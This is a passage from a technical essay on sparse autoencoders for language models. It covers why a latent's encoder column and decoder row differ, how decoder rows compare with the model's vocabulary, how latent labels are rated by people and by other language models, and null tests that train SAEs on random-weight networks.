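So the correct column and the correct row differ, even though both belong to one feature. The column has length 1.25, so its cosine with d1 is 1/1.25 = 0.8, an angle of about 37°. In general, if c is the overlap between d1 and d2, the column points along d1 − c·d2, which is d1 without the part that lies along d2. This vector's dot product with d1 is 1 − c² and its length is √(1 − c²), so the cosine is √(1 − c²). In more than two dimensions, other columns would also give zero for beer, but none of them has a higher cosine with d1. An overlap of 0.1 leaves the column and row nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.995, while an overlap of 0.9 gives a cosine of 0.44.

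### Why large dictionaries need thresholds

If we add a third feature, "cider", with direction (0.6, −0.8), the column (1, −0.75) gives a reading of 1.2 on it, twice what d1 would give. No column can detect wine and still read zero on both beer and cider, because only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. The same problem arises whenever the other directions in a dictionary span the whole space, as they almost certainly do with 32 latents per dimension.

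The SAE can instead allow some interference and set a threshold above it. If the encoder column is d1, beer or cider at strength 1 gives 0.6 and wine at strength 1 gives 1, so a JumpReLU threshold of 0.8 separates them. A ReLU latent can use a bias of −0.6, but this also lowers the wine reading from 1 to 0.4. Neither method works for beer at strength 2, which gives 1.2, or for beer and cider together at strength 1 each, which produce the same vector as wine at strength 1.2.

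The best encoder column for wine therefore depends on which other features exist, how strongly they fire and which of them tend to occur together, so you can't work out what the latent detects from the column alone.

When a latent fires also depends on the activation function. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent fires only if its reading is among the k highest, so whether it fires also depends on the other latents' columns. A reading is a dot product, so it grows with the length of the activation vector as well as its alignment with the encoder column. According to *Size Doesn't Matter*, under BatchTopK, tokens with long activation vectors raise every latent's reading and take up more of the batch's active latents, whatever the tokens are about.

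### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists faced this problem years earlier, when they trained linear models to detect mental states from brain recordings and then interpreted the weights as maps of the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. An encoder column is a kind of filter, and a decoder row is a kind of pattern.

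Their simplest example has two recording channels. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in channel 1. A surgeon who used the filter to locate the signal would conclude that both sites carry it and might cut in the wrong place.

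In another example, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition the researchers want to detect, and channel 2 has essentially none (0.04). The best linear classifier still gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because this cancels correlated noise and raises the correlation to 0.92. A filter's weights both amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and inspecting them is not enough to separate the two effects.

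With the data's covariance, however, the pattern can be calculated. If W holds the filters as columns, Σ_x is the covariance of the data and Σ_ŝ is the covariance of the filters' outputs, then the patterns are

A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

For a single filter, this is the average change in each channel when the filter's output rises by one. Neuroscientists still use the formula; for example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity.

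The theorem doesn't cover SAEs, because it assumes linear filters and no more filters than channels. But Haufe and colleagues also show that their formula gives the same answer as a least-squares regression of the data on the filter outputs, and the regression does apply to SAEs. If an SAE's firing strengths are held fixed, the decoder rows that minimize the squared error are the solution to this kind of regression, ignoring any constraint on their length. So a decoder row is roughly the latent's average contribution to the activation vector per unit of firing, given what the other latents contribute.

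This also limits what we can learn from a decoder row. Haufe and colleagues warn that patterns are only as correct as the decomposition they come from. If a latent fires on wine and also on car tyres, regression will give it a row that blends the two.

### Untied weights and measured cosines

Autoencoders with one hidden layer often have tied weights, meaning that each unit uses the same vector for input and output. Bricken and colleagues left the weights untied. They found that when latents had similar decoder rows, their encoder columns were further apart than the rows, which reduced confusion between the latents. For example, three latents respond to different kinds of base64 strings (binary data written as ordinary characters). Their decoder rows are close together, as you'd expect for such similar text, while their encoder columns are similar but less close.

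Bricken and colleagues published their paper with a comment by Neel Nanda, an outside researcher. Nanda had trained an SAE on a different one-layer language model and found that the median cosine between a latent's encoder column and decoder row was only 0.5, an angle of 60°. His explanation, as in the wine and beer example, was that the encoder finds the best direction for detecting a feature despite interference, while the decoder approximates the feature's true direction.

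Many small overlaps with neighbouring latents can lower the cosine between a latent's encoder column and decoder row to 0.5. If the column must be perpendicular to 75 mutually perpendicular directions that each overlap with the row by 0.1, the highest possible cosine is √(1 − 75 × 0.01) = 0.5. A single neighbour would need an overlap of 0.87 to have the same effect, which seems too high for a typical latent.

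*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measures the cosine between each latent's encoder column and decoder row at every layer of two larger models. For the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, the layer average is about 0.8 over most of the network and falls to about 0.55 in early layers. For the Llama Scope SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, the average is well below the Gemma values throughout. All of these averages are far from chance, since two random vectors in a few thousand dimensions have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The difference between Gemma and Llama is harder to interpret because the SAEs also differ in size, with 32,768 latents for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma.

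A low cosine could have causes other than interference from particular features. If the activations barely vary along some direction, a component of the encoder column along that direction has almost no effect on the reading, so training to reduce reconstruction error does little to remove it. Feature absorption also increases the angle between the encoder column and the decoder row.

The most extreme mismatch occurs in latents that hardly ever fire. In Nanda's SAE, more than half the latents belonged to a cluster of these, with nearly identical encoder columns. On one input, 95% of the cluster fired together. Their decoder rows had nothing in common, and Templeton, Batson and Henighan describe them as indistinguishable from random in *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*. Judged by their encoder columns and decoder rows, these latents all detect the same thing but each writes something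 different. Bricken and colleagues regard such clusters as an artefact of SAE training.

*Aligned Training* (2026) uses the dot product, rather than the cosine, to compare a latent's encoder column and decoder row. If a latent by itself reconstructs an input equal to α times its decoder row, it must fire at exactly α, which requires a dot product of 1 (ignoring biases). In the wine example, the dot product is 1 although the cosine is 0.8. The dot product measures whether a latent reconstructs its own direction at the right strength, while the cosine also depends on what else the column has to suppress. Across modern SAE designs, the dot products form two clusters, and latents with higher values tend to have higher automated interpretability scores. The correlation is only 0.32, so it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores.

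Agreement between a latent's encoder column and decoder row doesn't show that the latent is monosemantic either. The latent that mixed music and opera had them in about the same proportion in both vectors.

### Comparing latents with the vocabulary

Cosines measure how far the two vectors differ but not what either one represents, so Liu and Deng compare each vector with the network's vocabulary. A language model's embedding matrix turns each input token into a vector, and its unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score (a logit) for every possible next token. Multiplying an encoder column by the embedding matrix gives one number per token, indicating which input tokens are likely to switch the latent on. Applying the network's final normalization to a decoder row and then multiplying by the unembedding matrix indicates which next tokens the latent promotes.

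The calculation needs no text and no second language model to write descriptions. In the SAE for layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, one decoder row most strongly promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and similar tokens, and another promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust".

To count such latents, Liu and Deng score each list of tokens on three criteria:

- how similar the spellings of the top ten tokens are
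- how similar their embeddings are
- how far the scores of the top 100 tokens are concentrated on a few of them

Each cutoff for decoder rows is the median for a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The encoder cutoffs come from an early layer. A latent has to pass all three tests. On average across layers, 24.0% of decoder rows pass in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B.

Those percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. When each criterion passes half the latents in the calibration layer, the share passing all three there would be 12.5% if the criteria were independent and 50% if they always agreed, so a figure around a quarter is partly built in. Moving the cutoffs changes the average pass rates a great deal:

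| Cutoff percentile (higher is stricter) | Gemma-2-2B rows | Gemma-2-9B rows | Llama-3.1-8B rows | Gemma-2-2B columns | Gemma-2-9B columns | Llama-3.1-8B columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% | 48.8% | 44.9% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% | 24.7% | 25.2% | 8.9% |
| 75 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 3.2% |

The variation with depth is more robust than the averages, especially for decoder rows. In both Gemma models, the pass rate for columns and rows is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama, almost no decoder rows pass in the early layers but over half pass in the last one, whereas the rate for encoder columns starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the network.

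Liu and Deng conclude that latents in Llama's early layers specialize in recognizing input tokens and those in its late layers in predicting output tokens. The split is harder to see in Gemma because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and its encoder columns and decoder rows are more alike to begin with.

Despite the Llama result, the early latents may detect and write the same concept. An early decoder row feeds into many further layers, while the unembedding matrix is designed for vectors at the end of the model. The row could carry the concept in a form that only later layers turn into a prediction.

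*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares a latent's decoder row with the embedding of the token on which the latent fires most strongly. The average cosine similarity is 0.674 for latents that respond to a single token and 0.392 for polysemantic ones. So for single-token latents, what triggers the latent and what it writes largely match, though the match is weaker in deeper layers.

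The vocabulary comparison can fail a monosemantic latent or pass one that isn't monosemantic. A latent that fires only inside quotation marks would respond to one concept, but its token list might look random because the words people put in quotation marks have no common theme. A latent that fires on several unrelated things could still have a decoder row with a coherent token list. One latent that passes in Gemma-2-9B has the list "Ex", "ex", "EX", "exh", "EXC", "eks", which is a spelling pattern more than a meaning.

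Liu and Deng also asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, another language model, whether lists of top tokens had one coherent meaning. Its answers matched their classification about nine times in ten. However, the test left out borderline cases by using only latents that passed all three criteria or failed all three, and the model was given only the tokens, with no information about when the latents fire.

### Latents that act on attention

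A decoder row with no recognizable tokens may still have a specific effect inside the network. Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head computes a query vector and a key vector at every position, and a position receives more information from another when the dot product of its query with the other's key is larger. Liu and Deng multiply each decoder row by the query and key matrices of the next layer, then calculate how attention would be distributed among all the latents in the dictionary.

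A latent counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten latents. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of latents are query specialists, compared with 40% in Gemma-2-2B and 10% in Llama. A key hub is a latent that receives more than 25% of the attention, on average, from each of its ten strongest queries. Key hubs are much rarer, making up 6% of latents in Gemma-2-9B, 3% in Gemma-2-2B and 1% in Llama.

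The number of specialists in the Gemma models rises and falls every two layers, which matches how the models' layers alternate between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Llama's layers don't alternate this way, and the pattern is absent there. Decoder rows seem to reflect how the network processes information as well as what the text is about.

The exact percentages again mean little, because the calculation has each latent compete with the entire dictionary, while only a few hundred might be active at once in a real text. These latents overlap a lot with those that have coherent token lists, although latents with coherent lists tend to have weaker attention scores in Gemma and in the later layers of Llama. In Llama's early layers, this relationship can reverse.

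A latent could still stand for a single concept. For example, a latent that directs attention to the subject of a sentence might fire only on verbs. But the label "verbs" would describe when it fires and omit its effect on attention.

### What the ablations test

These calculations use only weights, so Liu and Deng checked them by ablation in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took up to 100 latents with coherent token lists from each of 16 layers. They ran the model on the text where each latent fires most strongly, set the latent to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they ablated a latent that failed all three criteria, fired at the same position and had a decoder row of nearly the same length. The median change in a layer was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen latents and at most about 0.13 for the comparison latents. The chosen latent had the larger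 effect in 88–100% of pairs.

This is good evidence that the decoder rows affect the tokens they point to, but weaker evidence that these latents matter more than others. Liu and Deng picked the token from the chosen latent's own list, so there was no particular reason to expect the comparison latent to affect it. They also matched the lengths of the decoder rows but not how strongly the latents fired, and the chosen latent was at its peak. Since an ablation removes the row multiplied by the firing strength, it probably removed much more for the chosen latent. The chosen latents also changed the whole next-token distribution far more, which resolves the concern about the choice of token but not the one about firing strength.

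The attention results have the same weakness. Removing a query specialist changed its head's attention pattern a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison latent, and removing a key hub had 9 to 37 times the effect. But the absolute change for key hubs was tiny, typically about a thousandth of the attention from later positions.

Ablation can't test the encoder column, as Liu and Deng acknowledge. Setting a latent to zero removes its decoder row's contribution, regardless of what made the latent fire. Their claims about input tokens rest on the weights and on the language model's evaluation of the token lists.

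### Which vector supports which claim

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, similarly give the two directions different uses in image networks. (They call the direction that writes a concept "encoding" and the one that reads it "decoding", the reverse of SAE usage.) The reading direction locates a concept in an image, for example by marking the patches that contain sky. Changing the activations along the writing direction shows how the network's prediction responds to more or less sky. You need both directions to work out how much the sky in one patch contributed to a prediction.

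Swapping the two vectors causes errors, as the wine example shows. Searching for wine with the decoder row (1, 0) gives a reading of 0.6 on beer. Trying to add wine to the activations with the encoder column (1, −0.75) also suppresses beer, lowering the reading of the clean beer detector (0, 1.25) by 0.94. Adding the decoder row leaves that reading unchanged.

When a latent fires depends on its encoder column, bias and activation function and, in TopK designs, on the competing latents, so a claim about its firing needs evidence about these. What the latent contributes depends on the decoder row, which is why some researchers choose latents for steering by their effect on the output. Interference alone can produce a cosine of 0.8 or even 0.5 between the two vectors, so such a value doesn't rule out that both serve one concept. But it does mean that a label based on the text where a latent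 fires describes the encoder's side, and researchers need to check separately whether it also fits the decoder row.

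## Ratings of what latents respond to

People usually label a latent by reading the passages on which it fires and noticing what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues did this for an entire dictionary in 2023, and their results made the single-concept interpretation much more persuasive. Later researchers have scaled up their methods and found problems with them.

### The 2023 model

Their one-layer model, with a single attention layer before its neurons, is about the simplest language model that has polysemantic neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, a lot for such a small model, hoping that long training would give cleaner representations. In a one-layer model, a latent has a nearly linear effect on the scores of possible next tokens, so its decoder row shows fairly directly which tokens it promotes.

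The SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron. They set aside 168 latents that never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million. Their ratings describe only the remaining 89% of latents.

### The Arabic-script latent in detail

To find out whether a latent fires on a concept, you need an independent way of telling when the concept is present. Arabic script makes this easy because its characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. Bricken and colleagues built a detector that estimates how much more likely a string is in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole.

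Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. The weakest firings are therefore mostly on other text, but they are far from random, since 25% is still nearly 200 times Arabic script's share of the training tokens.

The latent also fails to fire on some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-". The tokenizer splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the latent typically fires only on the second, while a different latent fires on the first.

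Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the detector's output. If both signals were simply on or off, the correlation for a rare concept would be roughly the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity, so a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This estimate is rough because the latent's firing varies in strength, but it is consistent with several latents together representing Arabic script.

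Bricken and colleagues examined three more latents in the same way. The correlations were 0.80 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64 strings. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the detectors. The base64 detector also picks up hexadecimal strings, which have a separate latent. In all but two of the displayed cases where the DNA latent and its detector disagreed, the text was DNA or a prefix that introduces it. For example, the latent fired on sequences with spaces between the letters, which the detector missed.

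When the researchers set the Arabic latent to zero, the model predicted Arabic text less well. They also found a very similar latent in a second network. But they say they chose these four concepts because it was easy to write detectors for them, and nobody has a simple formula for detecting, for example, text about fantasy games.

### A blinded rating

For a more typical latent they relied on human judgement. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum and sampled text evenly from them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the unit and then scored individual intervals against it, giving:

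- up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the most active tokens fit it
- up to 3 for how well the next tokens that the unit promotes fit it
- up to 3 for how specific it is

The maximum is 14. (A unit that lost points on its promoted tokens could regain one if the tokens that fitted had clearly larger effects than those that didn't.)

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about the typical neuron. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable.

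A slightly generous rater is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Still, the only rater had a stake in the result, and we can't tell how far another person would have agreed. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since someone who knew what neurons in this model usually look like could probably have guessed the type of many units. The rubric also puts most of its weight on firing, so a latent could score 11 without any points for the tokens its decoder row promotes.

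### Automated scoring

Nobody can rate thousands of latents by hand, so Bricken and colleagues adapted a procedure that researchers at OpenAI had devised for neurons. It uses one language model, here Claude 2, both to write descriptions and to test them:

1. Claude receives 49 short passages with the latent's firing strength on each token, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 9. Ten passages come from the highest interval, two from each of 12 lower intervals and five from random text. The other ten contain the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly, but in different contexts.
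2. Claude writes a short description of what makes the latent fire.
3. In a new conversation, Claude receives only that description and 60 unseen passages of nine tokens each. It predicts the firing strength on all 540 tokens.
4. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

The lower intervals matter because a polysemantic unit can respond to only one concept at the top of its range. For example, a neuron might fire on recipes at strengths of 4 to 10 and on tennis reports at strengths of 1 to 4. Its twenty strongest examples would all be recipes, so anyone who saw only these would call it a recipe neuron. Adding random text to the test would hardly help, because random text is rarely about tennis. The test needs examples from the lower part of the range to show that the neuron also responds to tennis.

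The passages with familiar tokens in unfamiliar contexts test for a different mistake, which is describing the token but leaving out the context. For example, one latent fires on "the" in text about machine learning. The description "the word *the*" would do well on most of that latent's examples but would wrongly predict that it fires on "the" in a novel.

Claude predicted the firing of latents considerably better than that of neurons. The researchers also asked it to use each description to judge which next tokens the latent or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some evidence that a label based on firing also fits the decoder row, though 74% is probably higher than Claude could have reached from the firing alone, because it had seen the ten most strongly promoted tokens when it wrote each description.

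Scores also depend heavily on the mix of test passages. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the passages to match how often each kind occurs in ordinary text, many latents' scores fell almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. A typical latent fires so rarely that nearly all the weight goes to text where it doesn't fire, and even a few false predictions of firing there greatly reduce the correlation. The researchers object that this weighting favours overly restrictive descriptions, which mostly cover what a latent *doesn't* fire on.

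### Scoring at scale

Predicting how strongly a latent fires on every token takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that it is also mostly unnecessary, because a latent is inactive on almost all tokens and the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all. They replaced the predictions with yes-or-no questions that take less compute. In a detection test, a language model is given a description of the latent and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens.

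Llama 3.1 70B wrote each description from 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Describing a million latents this way would cost about $200. Scoring 100,000 of them with the same model would cost about $600 by detection and at least $3,600 by the older method.

To check the tests, people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.59 with detection scores and 0.60 with scores from the older method. Fuzzing and detection therefore agree with people about as well as the older method does, and they take less compute. This agreement is good enough for comparing whole dictionaries, but not for deciding between competing descriptions of one latent.

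Larger SAEs scored higher, and latents scored well above neurons, but individual latents varied a lot. The researchers listed some of the latents that fired on a randomly chosen sentence. One, which Llama described as responding to feminine third-person pronouns and nouns, scored 0.95 and 0.88 on the two tests. Another, described as "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", scored 0.70 and 0.57. Guessing gives 0.5, so a latent can beat chance on both tests without responding to anything a person would call one concept.

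The tests used 100 passages on which the latent fires and 100 on which it doesn't, so a description can score well even if it would produce many false positives in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues point out that a latent fires in fewer than one in 10,000 of the relevant contexts. At that rate, if a model using the description is right about 90% of both kinds of passage, 10,000 ordinary passages would contain about one on which the latent fires and about 1,000 on which the model wrongly predicts that it does. The score doesn't show whether the description fits those 1,000 passages, in which case the latent's sensitivity to the concept is about 0.1%, or the model misjudged them, in which case the latent may be fine.

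Ratings also cover rarely firing latents poorly. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 30% fired no more than 200 times on 10 million tokens of web text and 15% never fired, so the researchers had few or no examples from which to describe them. This was partly because they used short passages. With passages of the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never fired.

### Similar images

With images you can measure coherence without writing any descriptions. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, studied SAEs for CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a shared space. They rescale a unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and use a separate image network, DINOv2, to measure the similarity s between every two images. If a₁ and a₂ are the rescaled activations on two images, the unit's monosemanticity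 score is

sum of a₁·a₂·s over all pairs ÷ sum of a₁·a₂ over all pairs

So the score is an average similarity in which pairs count more if the unit fires strongly on both images.

To test whether people agree with this score, the researchers showed 71 users pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Three users answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time across 1,000 questions. Agreement was 100% when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 56.6%, barely better than chance, when they differed by less than 0.1.

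The best neuron in each CLIP layer tested scored 0.01. In SAEs with no more latents than neurons, the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the SAE design. At this size, about 90% of latents in the last layer scored higher than the neurons.

The neurons' scores are partly an effect of the formula. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show koalas, and koala images have a similarity of 0.9 to one another while all other pairs have zero. A latent that activates at 1 on koalas and 0 on everything else scores 0.9. A neuron that activates at 1 on koalas and 0.5 on nearly everything else scores below 0.001, even though its top 100 images are all koalas. CLIP's neurons are rarely at their minimum, so almost every pair of images counts towards their scores.

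Very high scores can mislead as well. The best latents reached 1.00 when there were 64 times as many latents as neurons, but a latent that fires on only two images gets their similarity as its score, so two near-identical photographs would be enough for a score of about 1.00. Scores across the whole dictionary rose until there were four times as many latents as neurons, then declined. A latent for "red things" might score low despite having one clear concept, because DINOv2's embeddings of red things needn't be similar.

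### Weak activations

In Jermyn's ratings, a latent's label fit less well when the latent fired more weakly. Paulo and colleagues found the same with automated tests. The drop was largest for descriptions written only from examples where the latent fired most strongly, which might suggest that the descriptions caused the drop.

Flawed descriptions can't be the only reason weak activations are harder to interpret. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), raters see several passages on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and try to pick the odd one out. They need no description, yet the task is still easier with strong activations than with weak ones. Human and language-model raters largely agree on which latents are easy, with a correlation of 0.84. So the passages on which a latent fires weakly have less in common than those on which it fires strongly.

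Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent at a slight angle to the right direction would respond to other features when weakly active. Suppose the encoder column for Arabic script is tilted 15° towards a perpendicular direction for Cyrillic script, and each feature has a maximum strength of 10. Arabic at full strength gives a reading of 9.7, and Cyrillic at full strength gives 2.6. If the two scripts never occur together, every reading above 2.6 comes from Arabic. Lower readings can come from either script, and if Cyrillic is much more common, it will account for most of them.

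A latent with a 15° lean is arguably very nearly right, but a lean of that size can still reflect a systematic error. In the synthetic experiments, the latent that systematically mixed music and opera leaned by about the same amount. Interference from overlapping features can also produce weak activations, even when the latent's directions are correct. We therefore can't distinguish systematic mixing from interference just by seeing that strong activations are clean and weak ones are messy.

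The usual defence is that weak activations don't matter much. If you add up activation strengths instead of counting tokens, most of the Arabic latent's activation comes from Arabic text. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the next-token scores is roughly proportional to its strength, so strong activations account for most of that effect. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument that weak activations matter as little in deeper models.

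I would add up the weak activations before dismissing them.

If 100 latents each fire at a strength of 1 and their decoder rows are perpendicular, together they contribute a vector of length 10, the same length as the contribution of one latent firing at 10. An SAE with hundreds of active latents per token could easily have that many weak ones. A higher threshold helps when using a latent as a detector. Requiring an activation above 5 raises the Arabic latent's specificity from 81% to 98%, but this misses Arabic text on which the latent fires less strongly.

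### Descriptions that are too broad

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and to miss polysemanticity. The choice of comparison text is part of the reason. If a latent fires only on drug doses but is described as "medical text", random passages will rarely reveal the mistake, because few of them are medical. The researchers instead look for sentences that don't activate the latent but closely resemble those that do. They also write descriptions with several components, which can cover a latent with more than one trigger.

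Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on a latent's strongest examples were specific but missed much of its range, while those based on the whole range were sometimes too vague to be useful. Better wording can only partly help when a latent's strongest activations support a precise label and its full range supports only a vague one. Such a latent doesn't respond to a single concept in any strict sense.

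Labels for abstract behaviour are especially easy to get wrong. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that seemed to represent reasoning because they fired more on reasoning text than on other text. They inserted tokens into text to test whether the tokens alone would activate the latents, and had a language model search for counterexamples. In another version of the study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, they conclude that SAEs can favour simple cues that accompany reasoning. A label such as "step-by-step reasoning" could therefore predict when a latent fires on ordinary text even if the latent responds to those cues rather than to reasoning.

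Other researchers have tried to improve the descriptions. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free prose with a structured language for describing patterns. Their descriptions are as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent, and in user studies they helped people form an accurate idea of what a latent does. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an AI agent propose competing descriptions, write prompts that would tell them apart and revise the descriptions based on the results. On Gemma 2 models, this worked better than writing a description in one attempt. Testing rival descriptions is an advance on summarising examples, but a more accurate description of a polysemantic latent doesn't make the latent monosemantic.

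### What a good description can show

"Academic citations or Korean text" is a clear description, and a language model could use it to predict when a polysemantic neuron fires. High scores therefore show that someone can describe a unit's firing, which is weaker than showing that the unit has one meaning. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses the term "monosemanticity assumption" for the idea that each latent stands for something with a single, human-interpretable meaning, and acknowledges that this idea is hard to state precisely.

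A good description also doesn't show that the latent matches one of the network's own features. Bricken and colleagues got a higher median automated score from a network with shuffled weights than from the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues got a score of 0.87 for SAEs with parts frozen at random values, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

A low score can also mislead, because a latent's effect on the output may be easy to describe even when the text on which it fires is not. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text on which it fires has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. Across the latents they tested, those with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency to have effects that were easier to describe.

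A much stricter test is to replace each latent's real activation with a prediction from its description. If the descriptions captured what the latents do, the network would still function. Bricken and colleagues raised this idea in 2023 but estimated that doing it naively for 100,000 latents would cost at least $12,500 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, carried out a version of it, first with a transcoder (a relative of the SAE that imitates a layer's computation instead of copying its activations) and then with an SAE. In the transcoder experiment, the substitution damaged the network's predictions by an amount statistically similar to replacing the transcoder's whole output with zeros. The SAE gave similar results.

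Small errors add up quickly in this test. If 50 of 10,000 latents are active, a false-positive rate of 1% would add about 100 false activations, twice the number of real ones. So the rewritten network could fail even if the labels were right about nearly every strong activation. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the descriptions need more detail.

Bricken and colleagues' best reply to the worry about describability is that labels based on firing often fit the latents' effects too, even though training did not optimise for this. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to compare firing with effects. It trains Gemma 3 models to describe a latent from its decoder row alone. The row is added to the model's activations while it reads a fixed prompt, and the later layers are trained to produce the latent's description on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. Those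 descriptions come from text on which the latent fires.

For latents outside the training set, a language model judged whether the new description agreed with the listed one. For an SAE about a quarter of the way through the largest Gemma model, the descriptions agreed for 52% of latents that met the training data's quality standard. Under a stricter standard, they agreed for 56% of latents from the whole dictionary and 80.5% of low-numbered ones, which this SAE's training prioritises. For a late layer of the smallest model, they agreed for about 5% of latents that met the training data's standard.

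When the descriptions agree, the decoder row evidently contains enough information to identify what the latent fires on, as you'd expect if both vectors stood for one concept. Disagreement is harder to interpret. The listed label might describe only what the encoder responds to, or the model might be bad at the task, particularly in late layers, where few layers remain to train. Meng and colleagues also filtered out latents whose examples lacked a coherent pattern, so agreement across a whole dictionary would presumably be lower.

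## Controls with random weights

High scores are evidence that latents stand for concepts only if meaningless latents would score lower. A null test checks this by running the same evaluation on a system that lacks the property you are looking for. If the scores hardly change, they can't be evidence of that property, although the original system may still have it.

Some researchers randomise the network's weights and train an ordinary SAE on its activations, to test whether the scores depend on anything the network learned. Others keep the trained network and freeze part of the SAE at random values, to test whether the scores depend on what the SAE learned.

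### A shuffled one-layer network

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer network, which keeps the distribution of weights but destroys their arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Its latents had a higher median automated score than those from the trained network.

Many of these latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The researchers classed a latent as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its top interval. The shuffled network had more of these latents than the trained one, and they fired more consistently on the same token, even at their weakest activations. A description such as "fires on the word *nature*" is about the easiest kind to write and test.

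The shuffled network's other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. These latents scored about as low as neurons, well below the trained network's multi-token latents. The higher median therefore came from a larger share of easy cases.

Human ratings favoured the trained network, partly because raters gave points when a latent promoted suitable next tokens, and the shuffled network's latents received none of these points. Claude's judgements about promoted tokens were right 74% of the time for the trained network and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, for the shuffled one. This second comparison is more informative because SAE training doesn't use the weights that come after the activations, so a description of when a latent fires can predict what it promotes only if the network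 connects the two.

The single-token latents still have meaning. Even a random network gives each token a consistent embedding, and "the word *nature*" is a concept that a person can name and check. A latent that fires only on that word is monosemantic, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

### Random networks up to 6.9 billion parameters

A one-layer network is a small test case, and you might expect training to matter more in a larger one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions:

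- all weights redrawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings kept
- the model as it was before any training

A stricter control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, which removed even the identity of the tokens.

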